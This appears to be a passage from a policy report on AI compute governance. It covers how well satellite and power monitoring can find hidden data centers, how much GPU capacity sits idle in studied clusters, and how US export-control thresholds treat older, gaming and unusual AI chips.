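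This is very little evidence for a limit at 10 MW. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's limit could lie anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to give a good estimate of how often it would fail on small sites. A program that could spot half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time.

The perfect score for larger sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many there were. If there were 30, for example, the program could miss nearly 10 percent of such sites on average and still have a 5 percent chance of finding all 30. They also give no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal in a search across a whole country. Any such test has to use data centers that are already known, which are probably easier to spot than the ones a government would be looking for.

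Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents relies on one analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. Their argument from cooling equipment supports a limit of roughly this size, since the distinctive cooling towers disappear at some size between 10 MW and 1 MW. 10 MW therefore seems a reasonable rough guide to where the search gets harder. A treaty that relied on detecting every site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need much better evidence.

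The difference between 3 and 10 MW matters for policy. The largest site the program missed could hold about 3,200 H100s, enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in three months.

### Too many candidates

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when its targets are rare. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW (a 70 percent confidence interval) and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. From these figures, Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers are above 1 MW.

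These numbers are now out of date. Pilz and Heim warned that they had probably missed data centers in China and some that companies run for themselves, and the construction boom since then must have added many more. Cleanview's tracker listed more than 500 planned data centers in the United States alone.

Suppose a government has a list of 30,000 candidate sites and that 10 of them are secret AI data centers. Its detector catches 90 percent of the secret sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will flag 9 secret sites and about 300 innocent ones. The share of flagged sites that are worth finding is:

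(*d* × *h*) ÷ (*d* × *h* + *f* × (*N* − *h*))

Here *N* is the number of candidates, *h* the number of hidden sites, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. With these numbers, 3 percent of the buildings inspectors visited would be secret data centers, or about one in 34.

Three hundred visits may be manageable for a government inspecting buildings on its own territory. It's harder to imagine China letting American inspectors into 300 innocent buildings, or the United States letting in Chinese inspectors. If the sites are small enough to resemble ordinary businesses, the search has to cover those businesses too, and the same 1 percent error rate produces 10,000 false alarms for every million candidates.

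A 1 percent false-positive rate may also be optimistic. Many candidates are data centers that do something other than AI, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images cannot show what happens inside a building. It also says automated detection of data centers is still mostly a concept, partly because they are hard to tell from other industrial sites.

### What combined methods could add

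Using several methods together can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the government in the example also checks the electricity records of every flagged site, and this test has the same error rates as the first. If the errors are independent, only 3 of the 300 innocent sites and 8 of the 9 secret ones would still be flagged. Most inspections would then find a secret site, but the government would have missed 2 of the original 10.

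Koopmanschap and Barten describe visual searches and power monitoring as independent, but they are probably less independent than the calculation requires. Cooling equipment removes the heat that electricity produces, so a building with an unusual amount of cooling is likely to use a lot of power too. A cryptocurrency mine could fail both tests. If one-fifth of the innocent sites failed the second test, 60 of them would remain, and only about one inspection in eight would find a secret data center.

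Reports from staff or suppliers are more useful as a second test, because their errors have little to do with a building's appearance or power use. Inspections are better still. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends satellite and aerial images, including infrared, mainly for choosing suspect sites for inspectors to visit.

The methods a government can combine depend on where it is looking. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from those that need its approval. Inspections need approval, and overflights and electricity records normally depend on cooperation too, but satellites can be used without approval. A government can therefore combine the most methods at home and the fewest in a rival country, where its doubts are likely to be greatest.

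Intelligence agencies may be able to find data centers that these public methods would miss. They can recruit informants and intercept communications, and they may have sensors unknown to open researchers. Ground sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions could help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but someone must first place them nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the true limit depends on what agencies can achieve with all their methods combined, which outsiders can hardly estimate.

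Researchers using public sources have improved quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI's catalog covered 15 percent of the world's AI compute in November 2025. By December 3, 2026, it covered an estimated 46 percent, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 79 percent. Since the world total also grew, the cataloged computing power may have risen from about 3 million to more than 20 million H100-equivalents. But most of this progress came from large sites, and owners had announced many of them. Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

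All these methods work less well when owners deliberately hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They instead use ownership records to set a rough upper limit. They think that roughly a million H100-equivalents would remain untraced after researchers had traced as many as they could, so no hidden cluster could be larger than that.

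Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers, partly because so few companies make the chips. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project are optimistic about both methods. *Introducing Plan A* reports their estimate that the United States and China, working together, could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips using the size of the largest data centers and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 750,000, enough to fill 75 data centers of 10,000 each, which satellites can probably find, or 750 data centers of 1,000 each, which they probably cannot.

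## How much GPU capacity is idle or forgotten, and who can see it?

A government that has located a data center and knows who owns its chips still cannot tell whether the chips are in use. Idle capacity is hardware, installed or in storage, that is doing no useful work at a given time. It differs from hidden capacity because the authorities may have a record of every idle chip. Idle chips still matter to the authorities because the owner or someone else could use them later, and compute governance depends on the assumption that idle hardware could not replace a large cluster.

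Nobody has a figure for idle GPUs worldwide. Researchers have measured individual clusters, mostly at universities and at companies that use GPUs for everyday services, and often found that the GPUs were lightly used. However, much of this unused capacity is not available to anyone else, and the studies do not cover the clusters where leading laboratories train their models.

### Five kinds of idle capacity

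People use "idle" for at least five different conditions:

- A chip is free for use if it is switched on and nobody has claimed it.
- A chip is reserved but unused if somebody has claimed it, and may be paying for it, but runs nothing on it.
- A chip may be running a job at low intensity.
- A new chip may be in a warehouse, or in a finished server that has no power yet.
- An old chip may be forgotten or retired but still work.

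What a party could know about each condition depends on its role. Users submit jobs, and the operator runs the cluster and assigns chips to those jobs with a program called a scheduler. The landlord supplies the building and the electricity. One company may fill all three roles, but often they are separate. The table shows what each party could normally know.

| Condition | User | Operator | Landlord | Manufacturer | Government |
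|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free for use | Only if the operator shares it | Yes, from the scheduler | Total power use | No | Only from the operator |
| Reserved but unused | Yes, for its own chips | Yes, if it records activity | Total power use | No | Only from the operator |
| Low intensity | Yes, with suitable tools | Yes, with suitable tools | Total power use | No | Only from the operator |
| Stored or awaiting power | No | Yes, from its inventory | Yes, if it runs the warehouse or supplies the power | The sale, but not the delay | That the chip exists, if it has sales or customs records |
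| Forgotten or retired | Perhaps a former user | Often not | Power use, if the machine is on | The original sale | The last holder on record, at best |

### What an average can hide

Suppose a company has 100 GPUs and reports an average utilization of 20 percent. Perhaps 20 GPUs are fully busy and 80 are free, or perhaps all 100 are running jobs that need only a fifth of each chip. The average is the same:

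(20 × 100% + 80 × 0%) ÷ 100 = (100 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 20%

The company could lend whole machines to others only in the first case. In the second, every GPU already holds a program and its data, so any new user would have to share a GPU. The same average could also mean that all 100 GPUs are fully busy for about five hours a day and free for the other 19.

Even 80 free GPUs may not be much use together. If the company keeps its 100 GPUs in 25 servers of four, the 20 busy ones could fill five servers and leave 20 empty. But if there were one busy GPU in each of 20 servers, only five servers would be empty, and the other 60 free GPUs would be spread across servers already in use.

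"Utilization" also has more than one definition. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports how much of the time a chip is doing any work at all. An Nvidia A100, the model before the H100, has 108 processing units called streaming multiprocessors. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) points out that a job that keeps only one of these units busy can register as 100 percent utilization. The paper instead measures the share of units that are active.

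The 40 percent utilization in the earlier estimates of training time is a different measure, the chips' arithmetic speed as a share of their maximum. A cluster training a model at 40 percent has no spare chips, because all of them are working on the model.

### Reserved but unused

The most extreme figures come from interactive work, in which people write a little code, test it and then edit it. *NotebookOS* (Carver, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Adobe's AI platform, which reserved GPUs for each user's session for as long as the session stayed open. Its main analysis uses measurements taken every 15 seconds from June to August 2021. The reserved GPUs were idle more than 81 percent of the time, and nearly 70 percent of them were never used during the session that held them. By the end of the three months, users were actively using only about 15 percent of the reserved GPUs.

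The reason is that half of the training tasks took two minutes or less, and users typically waited five minutes before submitting another. Many people also leave such sessions open to avoid having to shut them down. The paper appeared in 2025, but its data were already four years old and came from a single company, so the 15 percent figure is weak evidence about GPUs in general today.

Clusters that run jobs from a queue waste much less in this way, because a job gives up its GPUs when it ends. In Sheinberg and colleagues' data from a university cluster, jobs that never used their GPUs took up 2.8 percent of reserved GPU time. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same on Perlmutter, a US government-funded supercomputer with about 6,000 A100s. Of 118,276 jobs in July 2024, 14 percent never used the GPUs, but they took up only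 3 percent of the machine time.

Companies also reserve extra GPUs as a precaution. In *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed six months of records from 2025 for 155,410 GPUs shared by 81 departments of the Chinese company Alibaba. The departments claim more GPUs than they usually need so that they can cover daily peaks, equipment failures and special events. Alibaba offers them rebates for lending out unused GPUs. Around midnight, the departments release as much as 10,000 GPU-hours, and other jobs use about 90 percent of what they release.

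Alibaba also runs cheaper jobs that it can interrupt, usually within seconds, when a department wants its GPUs back. Jobs with guaranteed access claimed 68 percent of the cluster's GPUs, and interruptible jobs raised the total to 93 percent. An operator with good records can therefore find and fill most of its idle capacity, which leaves less for anyone else.

Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, searched the same records for jobs that received a GPU but never finished starting up, and found that these made up 52.7 percent of about 40 million job records. The typical record is for one GPU and less than half an hour, and a job that lasts a minute counts as much as one that lasts a month, so this does not mean that half of Alibaba's GPUs were waiting for software to load.

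### Running, but barely

Sheinberg and colleagues monitored 319 A100s for ten days in fall 2024, taking readings ten times a second. During the study, 150 people from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs, and 95 percent of the jobs requested a single GPU. Half of these single-GPU jobs used, on average, less than 5 percent of the chip's processing units.

That figure counts jobs rather than time. About a quarter of the jobs lasted less than ten minutes, so they had little effect on the total. Across the whole cluster, the average was 29 percent, which is still low. Yet users waited a median of nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several. Nearly all the chips were claimed, even though much of their computing power went unused.

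Alibaba's cluster shows the same contrast on a larger scale. More than half of its workload is models that answer live requests, such as those for product recommendations and chatbots. Their median use of the processing units was only 6 percent, although 93 percent of the cluster was allocated. The generative models among them used about 5 percent of the processing units but 94 percent of the GPU memory, because the chip has to keep the whole model in memory and spends much of its time fetching data. The remaining memory is too small for another large model.

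Alibaba could in principle run such models on the same GPUs as older, smaller ones that need little memory. This is difficult, according to Li and colleagues, because programs sharing a GPU can slow each other down and live services must respond quickly. Only about 2 percent of the GPUs that users request are for sharing.

A program can also occupy a chip while doing nothing. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power use and activity of 756 GPUs at a university every second from February 4 to March 7, 2026. In jobs lasting two hours or more, GPUs spent 24 percent of their time with no program loaded, 15 percent with a program loaded but inactive for at least five seconds at a time, and 61 percent active.

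The inactive programs were often waiting for data, and in the example that Lei and colleagues plot, each pause lasted about ten seconds. With present software, nobody could lend out a chip for ten seconds at a time. Loaded but inactive GPUs still used 10 percent of the energy in these jobs, more than the 7 percent used by GPUs with nothing loaded. When Lei and colleagues moved work onto fewer GPUs so that the rest could be fully idle, they saved energy, but users waited longer for answers.

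Perlmutter seems to be busier than these clusters. Sencan and colleagues found that 63 percent of jobs reached at least 75 percent GPU utilization, and that these jobs accounted for 80 percent of the machine time. But these figures are based on each job's peak utilization rather than its average, so they would include a job that reached 75 percent for a minute and then left the GPU idle for a day.

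### Free chips in the wrong places

Some of Alibaba's idle GPUs are unsuitable for the jobs in the queue. They may be spread over many servers, or their server may have no ordinary processor cores left to prepare data for them. About 5 percent of the idle GPUs could not be used for a request for one GPU and eight processor cores, and 28 percent could not be used for a request for eight GPUs and 128 cores.

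Large jobs have a further problem. Their GPUs constantly exchange data, so users often want all of them connected to the same network switch. Li and colleagues calculated how many jobs of 128 GPUs the cluster could accept with and without this condition:

| Chip | GPUs anywhere in the cluster | All GPUs on one switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 8 jobs | 0 jobs |
| Nvidia H20 | 32 jobs | 17 jobs |
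| "XPU-A" (another maker's chip) | 87 jobs | 77 jobs |

The GPUs don't have to be on one switch, but in a test, keeping them there made a common type of data exchange 27 percent faster. Someone willing to accept slower communication could use more of the scattered chips.

The XPU-A had the most spare capacity because users disliked it. On paper it is faster than the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China, but it initially achieved only 80 percent of the H20's performance on generative models because the software did not suit it. Jobs with guaranteed access took up only 43 percent of these chips. After Alibaba's engineers improved the software, demand from such jobs rose 2.5-fold. Better software can therefore make unwanted chips useful without any sale or shipment that a registry would record.

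The leftover room for 87 jobs of 128 GPUs amounts to about 11,000 XPU-As, which have the rated speed of roughly 2,300 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, which is generous for this chip, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about four months. The 4,000 or so H20s would need about 16 months. Someone would have to hold the chips for that whole time, and Alibaba would certainly notice, since it bills departments for what they reserve. But if a government is worried about the operator itself, this one company's spare capacity is enough to make the assumption about idle hardware doubtful.

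### What does the 5 percent figure measure?

The best-known figure for idle GPUs comes from Cast AI (2026), which has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells software that reduces cloud costs. It reported that average GPU utilization was 5 percent among the systems it analyzed. Knowles (2026), in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*, gives the sample as 23,000 clusters. A cluster here is any group of servers managed with Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across servers, and it may be too small to train a large model.

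Cast AI's figures come from direct measurements, not a survey, and the GPU data run to April 2026. The sample covers organizations that rent servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google and later used Cast AI's automation, and the company measured them before they switched it on. Organizations that look for help with cloud costs probably waste more than others, though nobody has checked how much more. The 23,000 clusters also supply the averages for ordinary processors and memory, so the number with GPUs may be much smaller.

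An average across clusters can also misrepresent how much of the total capacity is idle. If it gives every cluster equal weight, a startup with four rarely used GPUs counts as much as a company with 4,000 busy ones. One organization in the sample kept 136 H200s, a newer version of the H100, at 49 percent utilization, nearly ten times the average.

Cast AI concludes that organizations have about 20 times as much GPU capacity as their work consumes at any moment. The arithmetic is correct, but organizations could not necessarily give back 19 of every 20 GPUs, because some are partly busy, like the 100 in the example above. Cast AI also observes that use varies widely within a day, which suggests that customers rent enough for the busiest hours. They also hesitate to give up GPUs they may not get back. In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserving H200s by 15 percent, and Cast AI's president,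 Laurent Gil, thinks hoarding adds to the shortage.

None of this evidence describes frontier laboratories, which train models on dedicated clusters and have strong reasons to keep them busy. The Alibaba records leave out this kind of training because it runs on dedicated clusters. Five large American companies own most of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and Cast AI's sample does not measure how those companies use their own chips. Applying its figure to the full 20 million, which would imply that 19 million were idle, assumes that those companies' chips are used as little as the ones in the sample.

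### Chips in storage

New chips can sit idle when the buildings for them are not ready. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in autumn 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. He did not say how many. In China, the cause has sometimes been a lack of customers. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese news outlets, that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. That figure was a press estimate, not a measurement, and is now old.

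No public source gives the usual delay between the sale of a chip and its first use, but even a short delay would matter in a market that grows this fast. If the total computing power sold grows 2.5-fold per year and every chip waits *t* years before somebody switches it on, the share still waiting is:

1 − 2.5^(−*t*)

If new chips spend a month in storage before use, about 7 percent of all the computing power ever sold is waiting at any moment. With a three-month delay, the share is about 20 percent, or 10 million H100-equivalents if the total has reached 50 million. The true figure may be much smaller, but stored chips could easily make up a large part of the world's idle capacity.

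Uninstalled chips also differ from the other kinds in ways that matter for oversight. They are mostly new and fast, and they often come as complete servers, so nobody has to gather them from different machines. They use no electricity and give off no heat, so satellites and power companies have nothing to detect, and a chip that is switched off cannot respond to a location check. The buyer has a delivery record, and a government that tracks sales may have one too, but neither can tell from the paperwork whether a server is waiting for a power transformer or waiting to be moved elsewhere. US officials had the same difficulty with the boxed chips they saw at Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary.

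### Forgotten machines

Nobody has published a census of forgotten GPUs. The closest evidence is about a decade old and covers ordinary servers. Koomey and Taylor (2015), in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’*, examined nearly 4,000 servers belonging to customers of TSO Logic, a company that sells software for finding waste in data centers. They called a server comatose if it had done no useful computing for at least six months. About 30 percent met this definition, and the count excluded new machines that were waiting for work.

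One estimate of about 10 million comatose servers worldwide applies the share found at a few North American companies to an estimated 35 million servers. It therefore assumes that those companies are typical of the whole world. Using a larger sample, Koomey and Taylor (2017), in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, estimated the share at about 25 percent for companies that had not tried to remove such machines.

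Koomey and Taylor's most useful finding is that the comatose share fell after owners saw the data, from 34 percent in 2014 to 8 percent in 2015 in the four data centers they could follow. The owners could have found most of these servers earlier, but nobody had looked, and Koomey and Taylor note that many companies do not know how many servers they have. Moving to virtual machines, which let one server act as several, did not solve the problem, because about 30 percent of those were comatose too.

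The 25 percent figure can't be applied to AI chips, because a server with eight new GPUs costs several hundred thousand dollars and its owner has much more reason to keep track of it. Owners are more likely to forget hardware as it ages and loses value, or when the person who used it leaves. Universities are an obvious place to look for such hardware. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes research groups whose members each have their own GPU machine, with no shared view of who is using what and no alert when a machine is idle. The paper puts average use in such settings below 30 percent, though this is an expectation rather than a measurement.

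A forgotten machine that is still connected to a network is also a security risk, since it probably lacks recent updates. There seem to be no systematic figures on how long owners take to notice that someone else is using their GPUs. An owner who has overlooked six months of inactivity is unlikely to notice an intruder quickly, although a sudden rise in the electricity bill might alert them. The forgotten chips at any one site are probably few and old, which limits what an intruder could do with them.

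### Why counting chips does not measure idleness

A registry would not show whether a GPU is busy or idle, and public catalogs have the same limit. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* explains that its database selects clusters by chip type and theoretical performance, which measures what the hardware could do rather than how much it is used.

Electricity use is a poor guide to how many GPUs are idle. Lei and colleagues found that one GPU model, the L40S, drew about 35 watts with nothing loaded and about 110 watts with a program loaded but inactive. A room full of these GPUs could therefore triple its power use without doing any more work. Over the month, users' jobs accounted for 93 percent of the energy consumed by all 756 GPUs. But that total was only 42 percent of what the GPUs would have used at their rated maximum, and an outsider who knew only the 42 percent figure might think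 that more than half of them were free.

To learn more, a government would have to ask the operator. Collecting the data takes little computing power. The tool that Sheinberg and colleagues built takes ten readings a second and uses about 1 percent of one processor core on each server. Alibaba already samples every running task every 20 seconds. A regulator could ask for hourly totals of free, reserved and active GPUs, and for the largest block of free GPUs that could work together. It would not need the raw data, which could reveal a company's plans.

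Such reports would be most reliable when the operator has no reason to lie, for example when a cloud provider wants to know whether a stranger is using its spare machines. An operator with something to hide could report a secret job as idle time, and the regulator would need access to the chips or the network to find out. Activity logs also leave out machines that are switched off, so someone has to count the chips stored in a warehouse or closet in person.

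## Do older, consumer and unusual chips escape the rules?

Even a complete inventory of AI chips includes only hardware that meets its definition of an AI chip. US export rules define AI chips mainly by performance. Nvidia's leading data-center chip of 2017 falls below the limits, as do most gaming graphics cards. Much of this hardware can still train models, though more slowly and with more electricity.

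The EU and California thresholds count the operations used in training, whatever chip performs them, so they do not have this gap. The gap matters for rules that apply to the hardware itself, such as export controls, registries and most treaty proposals.

### How US rules define a covered chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

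An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts.

The limits are in entry 3A090 of the US control list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints in full. The entry covers any data-center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also covers slower data-center chips with a high enough performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The density threshold is 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, and 1.6 for those with a TPP of at least 2,400.

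BIS added the density test in October 2023 to stop buyers from replacing restricted chips with a larger number of small ones, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). A chip with a quarter of an H100's size and TPP would fall below the 4,800 TPP threshold, but the rules would still cover it because its density would be 19.

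These limits seem to be unchanged. The new controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, apply to the same entry, and *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, does not list a change to the performance limits among the rule's main changes.

Chip factories and packaging companies face a stricter test, because they may not know how a customer's design will perform. They must presume that an advanced processor is a covered data-center chip unless, for example, an approved designer vouches for its performance or it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This presumption applies only to them, so it does not help an official classify a used server.

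### Which hardware falls outside?

The table applies the limits to five Nvidia chips, using the company's published specifications.

| Chip | Launched | TPP | Performance density | Covered by entry 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (data center) | 2017 | 2,000 | 2.5 | No |
| A100 (data center) | 2020 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H100 (data center) | 2022 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Yes |
| RTX 3090 (gaming) | 2020 | 2,270 | 3.6 | No, because it is not a data-center chip |
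| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 2022 | 5,300 | 8.7 | Yes, but special license exceptions exist |

The A100 exceeds the main limit by only 4 percent, so the limit falls between the 2017 and 2020 generations of Nvidia's leading data-center chips.

The entry covers gaming chips only at a TPP of 4,800 or more, which excludes the RTX 3090 even though it meets the density threshold. Whether a chip counts as a gaming chip depends on whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centers, not on where the buyer installs it. BIS also disregards excluded chips when it classifies the computers that contain them, so filling a rack with RTX 3090s does not make it a covered server. Because the limit is fixed, fewer gaming chips will qualify for the exclusion as they get faster.

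Chips outside entry 3A090 still face some controls. According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, most GPUs fall under either 3A090 or another entry, 3A991, and the two have different license requirements. Separate rules restrict sales to particular buyers.

University clusters have no general exemption. Many use A100s, which the entry covers, but an American university can run its A100s or sell them to another American organization without an export license. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was never enforced, would have exempted orders up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s from licensing. US officials expected most orders from universities and medical institutions to qualify, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. The November 2026 rule removed the entire Diffusion Rule, including this exemption.

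Only some old cryptocurrency-mining equipment can be used for AI. Bitcoin miners use chips that can perform only one kind of calculation, which makes them useless for AI. Ethereum miners used ordinary GPUs, many of them gaming cards, until mining on Ethereum ended in September 2022. Those GPUs can do AI work, and many fall outside the entry.

The exclusions also affect the newest control. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send covered chips to a data center that gives companies from China or other listed countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Six thousand V100s have the same TPP, but the V100 is not among the covered items listed in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*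 (2026). Exporters would therefore apparently not need this license for a data center that uses only V100s.

### Why older chips are harder to govern

The rules cover most of the old hardware that matters for AI, but officials may still lose track of it as it is resold. A chip may go from a cloud company to a dealer, then to a smaller company, then to another dealer. If one sale in ten goes unrecorded, a registry will have a complete history for 90 percent of chips after one sale but only 73 percent after three.

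Export law places duties on later owners too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case review of direct exports of chips like Nvidia's H200 from the United States to China. It keeps a presumption of denial for chips that come from a third country or change hands within China. A Malaysian company selling its used H200s to a Chinese buyer therefore faces a stricter policy than an American exporter selling new ones.

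A buyer can also break the law by knowingly purchasing GPUs exported without the necessary license, even if the chips left the United States long ago. Mondaq suggests that data center operators check everyone in the chain of custody. This is reasonable for a new server, but a third or fourth owner may have only an invoice from the previous owner. Since November 2026, companies exporting covered chips without a license have had to warn recipients that some later changes of use will require permission. Chips sold earlier did not come with that warning.

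Scher and Thiergart recommended in 2024 that governments closely follow the resale of H100s throughout 2025, because most existing chips lack the security functions needed to monitor them remotely and someone has to find them by other means first.

Software updates can add some of these functions to an existing chip, but others depend on its physical design:

| Function | What an existing chip would need |
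|---|---|
| Report its identity and activity | A software or firmware update |
| Stop working unless someone renews its license | A firmware update, if the chip accepts only its maker's software and the owner cannot restore an old version |
| Give a signed answer to a location check | A firmware update if the chip already has a protected secret key, otherwise a second processor |
| Protect that key from someone who opens the chip | New silicon, or a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure |
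| Limit data exchange with distant chips | Changes to network equipment, which inspectors would have to monitor |

An update works only if the maker still issues it and the owner installs it. In 2025, Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation in version 13 of CUDA, its programming software. Nvidia could still write firmware for V100s if a government required it, but an owner who wanted to avoid monitoring could keep the machine offline.

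Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. Adding these processors to older chips makes less economic sense, because it takes eight V100s to match the total processing performance (TPP) of one H100. If each add-on costs the same, monitoring a given amount of computing power costs eight times as much with V100s.

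Physical oversight does not depend on a chip's age. Inspectors can count old chips, check that nobody removes them and put cameras in the room. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tax incentives or infrastructure support for universities and startups that move their few chips into large data centers. That would leave fewer buildings to inspect, although the owners would lose some control over their equipment.

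### How much computing power is old?

If yearly production of computing power grows by a constant factor *g*, the total ever produced grows by the same factor. The total *n* years ago was therefore smaller by a factor of *g*^*n*, which gives the share that is now more than *n* years old:

share older than *n* years = *g*^(−*n*)

Epoch AI estimates that *g* is about 2.5. The table applies this value to the earlier extrapolation of 50 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026. The last column assumes that 9 percent of working chips fail permanently each year.

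| Age | Share of all computing power ever sold | H100-equivalents sold | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 years | 16% | 8 million | 6 million |
| More than 3 years | 6.4% | 3.2 million | 2.2 million |
| More than 4 years | 2.6% | 1.3 million | 800,000 |
| More than 5 years | 1.0% | 510,000 | 290,000 |

The 9 percent figure comes from Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model in 2024. Over 54 days, faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted training on 16,384 H100s about 220 times, equivalent to 9 percent of the chips failing in a year. Many of those chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, so the rate of permanent loss may be lower. But these chips were new, and older ones may fail more often.

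Companies' accounts suggest that they expect to use servers for about five or six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period over which it writes off some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. But a server can keep running after it has been fully written off. In the university cluster described earlier, users were still waiting hours for A100s in 2024, four years after the chip's launch.

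There seem to be no good public figures on how many AI chips change hands after their first use. The estimates are also less reliable for earlier years, because Epoch AI's growth rate covers only the period since 2024. If production grew more slowly before that, the table understates the amount of old hardware.

Very little of this hardware falls outside the US definition because of its age. Chips more than six years old, roughly the V100 and its predecessors, would make up 0.4 percent of the total, or 200,000 H100-equivalents before subtracting any chips that have failed. Most of the computing power in the table comes from A100s, H100s and other chips that the rules cover but officials may have lost track of.

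### A small share can still exceed a low threshold

Each batch of chips becomes a smaller share of the world's computing power every year. But if the total sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old will always make up 6.4 percent of it, and their amount will also grow 2.5-fold a year. By the end of 2028, all 20 million H100-equivalents sold up to the end of 2025 will be at least three years old. If growth slows, the share of older chips will rise. At a steady 1.5-fold a year, it would be 30 percent.

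Better training methods also make a fixed set of chips more useful. At 40 percent utilization, 1,000 V100s would need more than six years to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold. If training efficiency triples each year, the lowest rate that Barnett collected, then after three years the same V100s could train a model as capable as today's 10^25-operation model in about 12 weeks.

That calculation overstates what the V100 can do, because the chip has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on an H100, and cannot use the 8-bit number formats that speed up training on newer chips. Future methods will probably suit future chips better than older ones. Still, an actor who could not buy new hardware might accept a training run that took several times longer.

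Old chips are easier to detect from outside in one respect, because they use more electricity for the same work. By Nvidia's specifications, V100s need about 3.4 times as much power as H100s for the same 16-bit speed. A 10-megawatt site, about the size at which satellite searches become difficult, could hold about 10,000 H100s, or only enough V100s to match about 3,000 H100s.

A government that mainly wants to watch the leading developers can safely give old hardware low priority. Old hardware deserves much more attention under a treaty with a threshold of 16 H100s or even 1,000. Such a treaty might fail because of a single cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, and the 2.2 million working H100-equivalents in the table could fill 2,200 clusters of that size.

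### Unusual designs

Groq and Cerebras build chips that rely on memory inside the processor instead of separate memory chips. Groq's chips have no high-bandwidth memory, yet the latest can move data at 150 terabytes per second, well over ten times the rate of Nvidia's B200. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, which gives it about 57 times the area of an H100.

The US definition can cover these designs even though they are not GPUs. Entry 3A090 includes neural processors, in-memory processors and chips designed for one application, among others. A chip's TPP is the total across all its processing units. Groq's first-generation chip has a TPP of about 6,000 by its published specifications, so the entry covers it.

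Chips without DRAM, the type of separate memory that GPUs use, are hard to compare with GPUs under the export rules. The January 2026 policy for exports to China sets limits of 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP) and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the bandwidth limit applies to the connection between the processor and its DRAM. Read literally, the rule gives a chip without DRAM a bandwidth of zero, however fast its internal memory is. Only the TPP limit would then constrain its performance, though officials could still refuse a license.

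A count of chips is even less informative, since a registry could list a Cerebras wafer and a small inference chip as one each. Converting both to H100-equivalents helps, but the conversion uses theoretical top speeds, and utilization can be from 10 to 50 percent depending on how well the work is optimized. Some new chips have one AI model built permanently into their circuits, so they can run that model very fast but cannot train another.

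These differences are a good reason to track each type of design separately. A registry could record a chip's memory, its connections to other chips, and its measured speed in typical training and inference jobs. Analysts could also track what limits each design, such as Cerebras's dependence on a special TSMC process, and revise their forecasts when a company overcomes that limit. Nvidia's $20 billion deal to license Groq's technology suggests that chips like Groq's could become common.

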